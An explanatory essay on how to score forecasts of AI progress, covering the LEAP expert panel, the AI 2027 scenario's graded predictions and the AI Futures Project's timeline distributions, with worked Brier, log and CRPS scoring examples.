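The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the existential risk tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts, usually known as LEAP, every month. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the project aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, drew responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

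LEAP asks for probabilities of events by a given date and for ranges around quantities. Its results show that a single expert figure can hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that when the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a summary of the fifth wave also oversimplified the results, making superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

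One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics objected, as the updated *Introducing LEAP* shows. An expected share of the panel is different from a probability of rapid progress, and it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Someone certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 should answer 23, but so should a very unsure forecaster who reports the average they expect and sees a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does.

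LEAP's questions about measurable progress are easier to score. One asks for the best "80 per cent time horizon" any AI system will reach by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task a system completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, with nearly eight months left, the best system had reached 3.1 hours.

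The question is about the best result so far, so the final answer can't be lower than 3.1 hours. Any expert whose range ended below that has already missed. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass the panel's median in just over two weeks and reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

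A median that turns out too low doesn't tell us whether the experts' ranges were too narrow. To judge that, we would need to know how often their ranges contained the outcome across many questions, and the institute doesn't appear to have published that figure yet. The outcome of this question may also be debatable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

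A good forecast of benchmark results also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of when AI will match people. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone who expects equally fast gains could still predict a late date if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability.

### What AI 2027 claimed

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They never said that it would probably come true in every detail. Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through a specific course of events even if it is unlikely. If a story contains 20 independent details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right,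 the chance that all 20 are right is 12 per cent.

The date was also a compromise. When the team started writing, the scenario's timeline roughly matched the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, although he still thought 2027 was the most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains.

A forecaster's most likely year can come well before their median. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2028, when the total reaches 50 per cent, and they think there is a 75 per cent chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that several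 newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new median, which exaggerated how much its views had changed.

The project publishes its members' probability distributions separately. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an "automated coder" would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it.

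| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model with different settings, yet Kokotajlo's range covers just over three years and Lifland's covers 43. Kokotajlo gives a 90 per cent chance that an automated coder will exist by April 2030, while Lifland gives only slightly over 50. Kokotajlo's Brier loss on that question will be 0.01 if one exists by then and 0.81 if not, while Lifland's will be about 0.25 either way. Kokotajlo's firmer forecast has the better expected score only if the true probability is above roughly 70 per cent.

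Less than three months later, new evidence surprised all of them. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up to 1.7 times the historical pace. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. If the estimate is right, his model's log loss on that question is at least 3.2.

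Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, and quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the result changed his views only slightly, and he thinks people whose views changed a lot had misjudged the situation beforehand.

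Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. At the end of 2027, a forecaster who said 65 per cent will have a Brier loss of 0.12 if such an AI exists and 0.42 if it doesn't. For one who said 35 per cent, the losses are reversed.

### The 65 per cent grade

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the pace of real events with the AI 2027 scenario. It used a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means the same pace as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. The project later revised this to closer to 0.75, and in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated 0.7 to 0.9.

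Two of the predictions show how such a ratio works. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much by October, after six months, so by simple division the pace was about a third of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, so the rise was about a fifth of the predicted one. Revenue, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

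The headline figure depends on how the graders combine these ratios. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The project prefers averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do.

Forecasters can use a pace ratio to see which way they were wrong and by how much, then adjust the rest of the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between roughly January and December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both figures by a pace ratio of 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to May 2029. At a ratio of 0.75, the period would run from August 2027 to about November 2028. A Brier loss of 0.2 can't be used this way because a forecast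 that was too high and one that was too low can both produce it.

But the ratio doesn't account for probability. Suppose one reader of *AI 2027* had given its timeline a 90 per cent chance of being right and another had given it 10. Both would get the same grade of 0.65, but if the timeline proved wrong, their Brier losses would be 0.81 and 0.01. The ratio therefore can't show whether the authors were overconfident. Errors can also cancel, because one quantity moving at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times that pace average out to 1.

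A wrong starting point can distort the ratio too. The scenario scored only 17 per cent on how much AI speeds up software research. A member of the project told a critic on the website Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the level of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. After METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, the project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and much of the growth since then only brought the figure up to the scenario's starting point. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress overall.

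Vague predictions are easier to judge correct. The scenario predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models, and the authors judged this correct. A reader commented that they had never defined "frequently" and that he had expected daily or weekly updates. The word works like a very wide range with unstated limits, and the authors themselves decided what fell within it.

Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on the measure used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's chart would suggest. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so a scenario could be on pace in METR's tests but well behind in office work.

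METR's measure allows a direct comparison between the *AI 2027* scenario and the LEAP panel. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* implies an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. If the final figure is 12 hours, the panel will have been closer, because that is 3.5 times its forecast and a tenth of the scenario's. At 40 hours, the panel would be closer in hours but the scenario would be closer as a ratio, which makes more sense for a quantity that grows by doubling.

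### Scoring a date before the event

A forecast of when something will happen can be partly scored before it happens. A probability distribution over dates gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, and each December we can check whether it has. We can score each of these probabilities with the Brier score and add up the results. The total is the part of the CRPS that covers the years already past, computed in whole-year steps.

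Suppose that at the start of 2027 two people forecast when an automated coder will arrive. Leila's forecast is narrow and centred on 2031. Hugo's is wide, with a 10 per cent chance for each year from 2027 to 2036. By the end of 2029, no automated coder has arrived.

| By the end of | Leila's probability | Leila's loss | Hugo's probability | Hugo's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 0.01 |
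| 2028 | 2% | 0.0004 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Total | | 0.01 | | 0.14 |

Until the event happens, the partial score rewards late forecasts, whatever their width. Leila is well ahead only because she gave the first three years a low probability. If her forecast had been just as narrow but two years earlier, she would have given probabilities of 10, 35 and 65 per cent, and her penalty would have been 0.56, four times Hugo's. Someone who said "never" would have a perfect score of zero so far.

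It also can't show who will win in the end. Suppose Leila's later probabilities are 35 per cent by the end of 2030, then 65, 90, 98 and finally 100 by the end of 2034. The next table shows the total losses by the end of 2036 for different arrival years of the automated coder.

| Arrives in | Leila's total loss | Hugo's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 2031 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 2033 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
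| 2036 | 4.33 | 2.85 |

Leila's lead of 0.13 at the end of 2029 is small compared with what either of them could still gain or lose. She stays ahead if the automated coder arrives between 2030 and 2032, but Hugo overtakes her if it arrives later.

The three annual scores also aren't separate tests. If Hugo's 10 per cent for 2027 was a mistake, it counts against him in all three years, because it is part of each running total. A survey can avoid this repetition by asking for the chance that the event happens in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hugo's answers would be 10, 11.1 and 12.5 per cent. Under the log score, his losses add up to 0.36, the same as for a single forecast of 30 per cent by the end of 2029. Leila's total is 0.11. These scores still can't assess what either of them said about the 2030s.

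The partial score is proper because it is a sum of Brier scores. It isn't strictly proper for the whole distribution, because a forecaster who knew scoring would stop in 2029 could write anything for later years.

A scorer also has to decide which version of a forecast to use. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027. Scoring only the latest version would let a forecaster drop each early date just before it proved wrong. Metaculus deals with this by averaging scores over the time a question is open.

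The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible, although the forecasters now call for a pause. If governments or companies deliberately slowed development and no automated coder existed by April 2030, the scorer would have to cancel the question, and Kokotajlo's 90 per cent forecast would receive no score.
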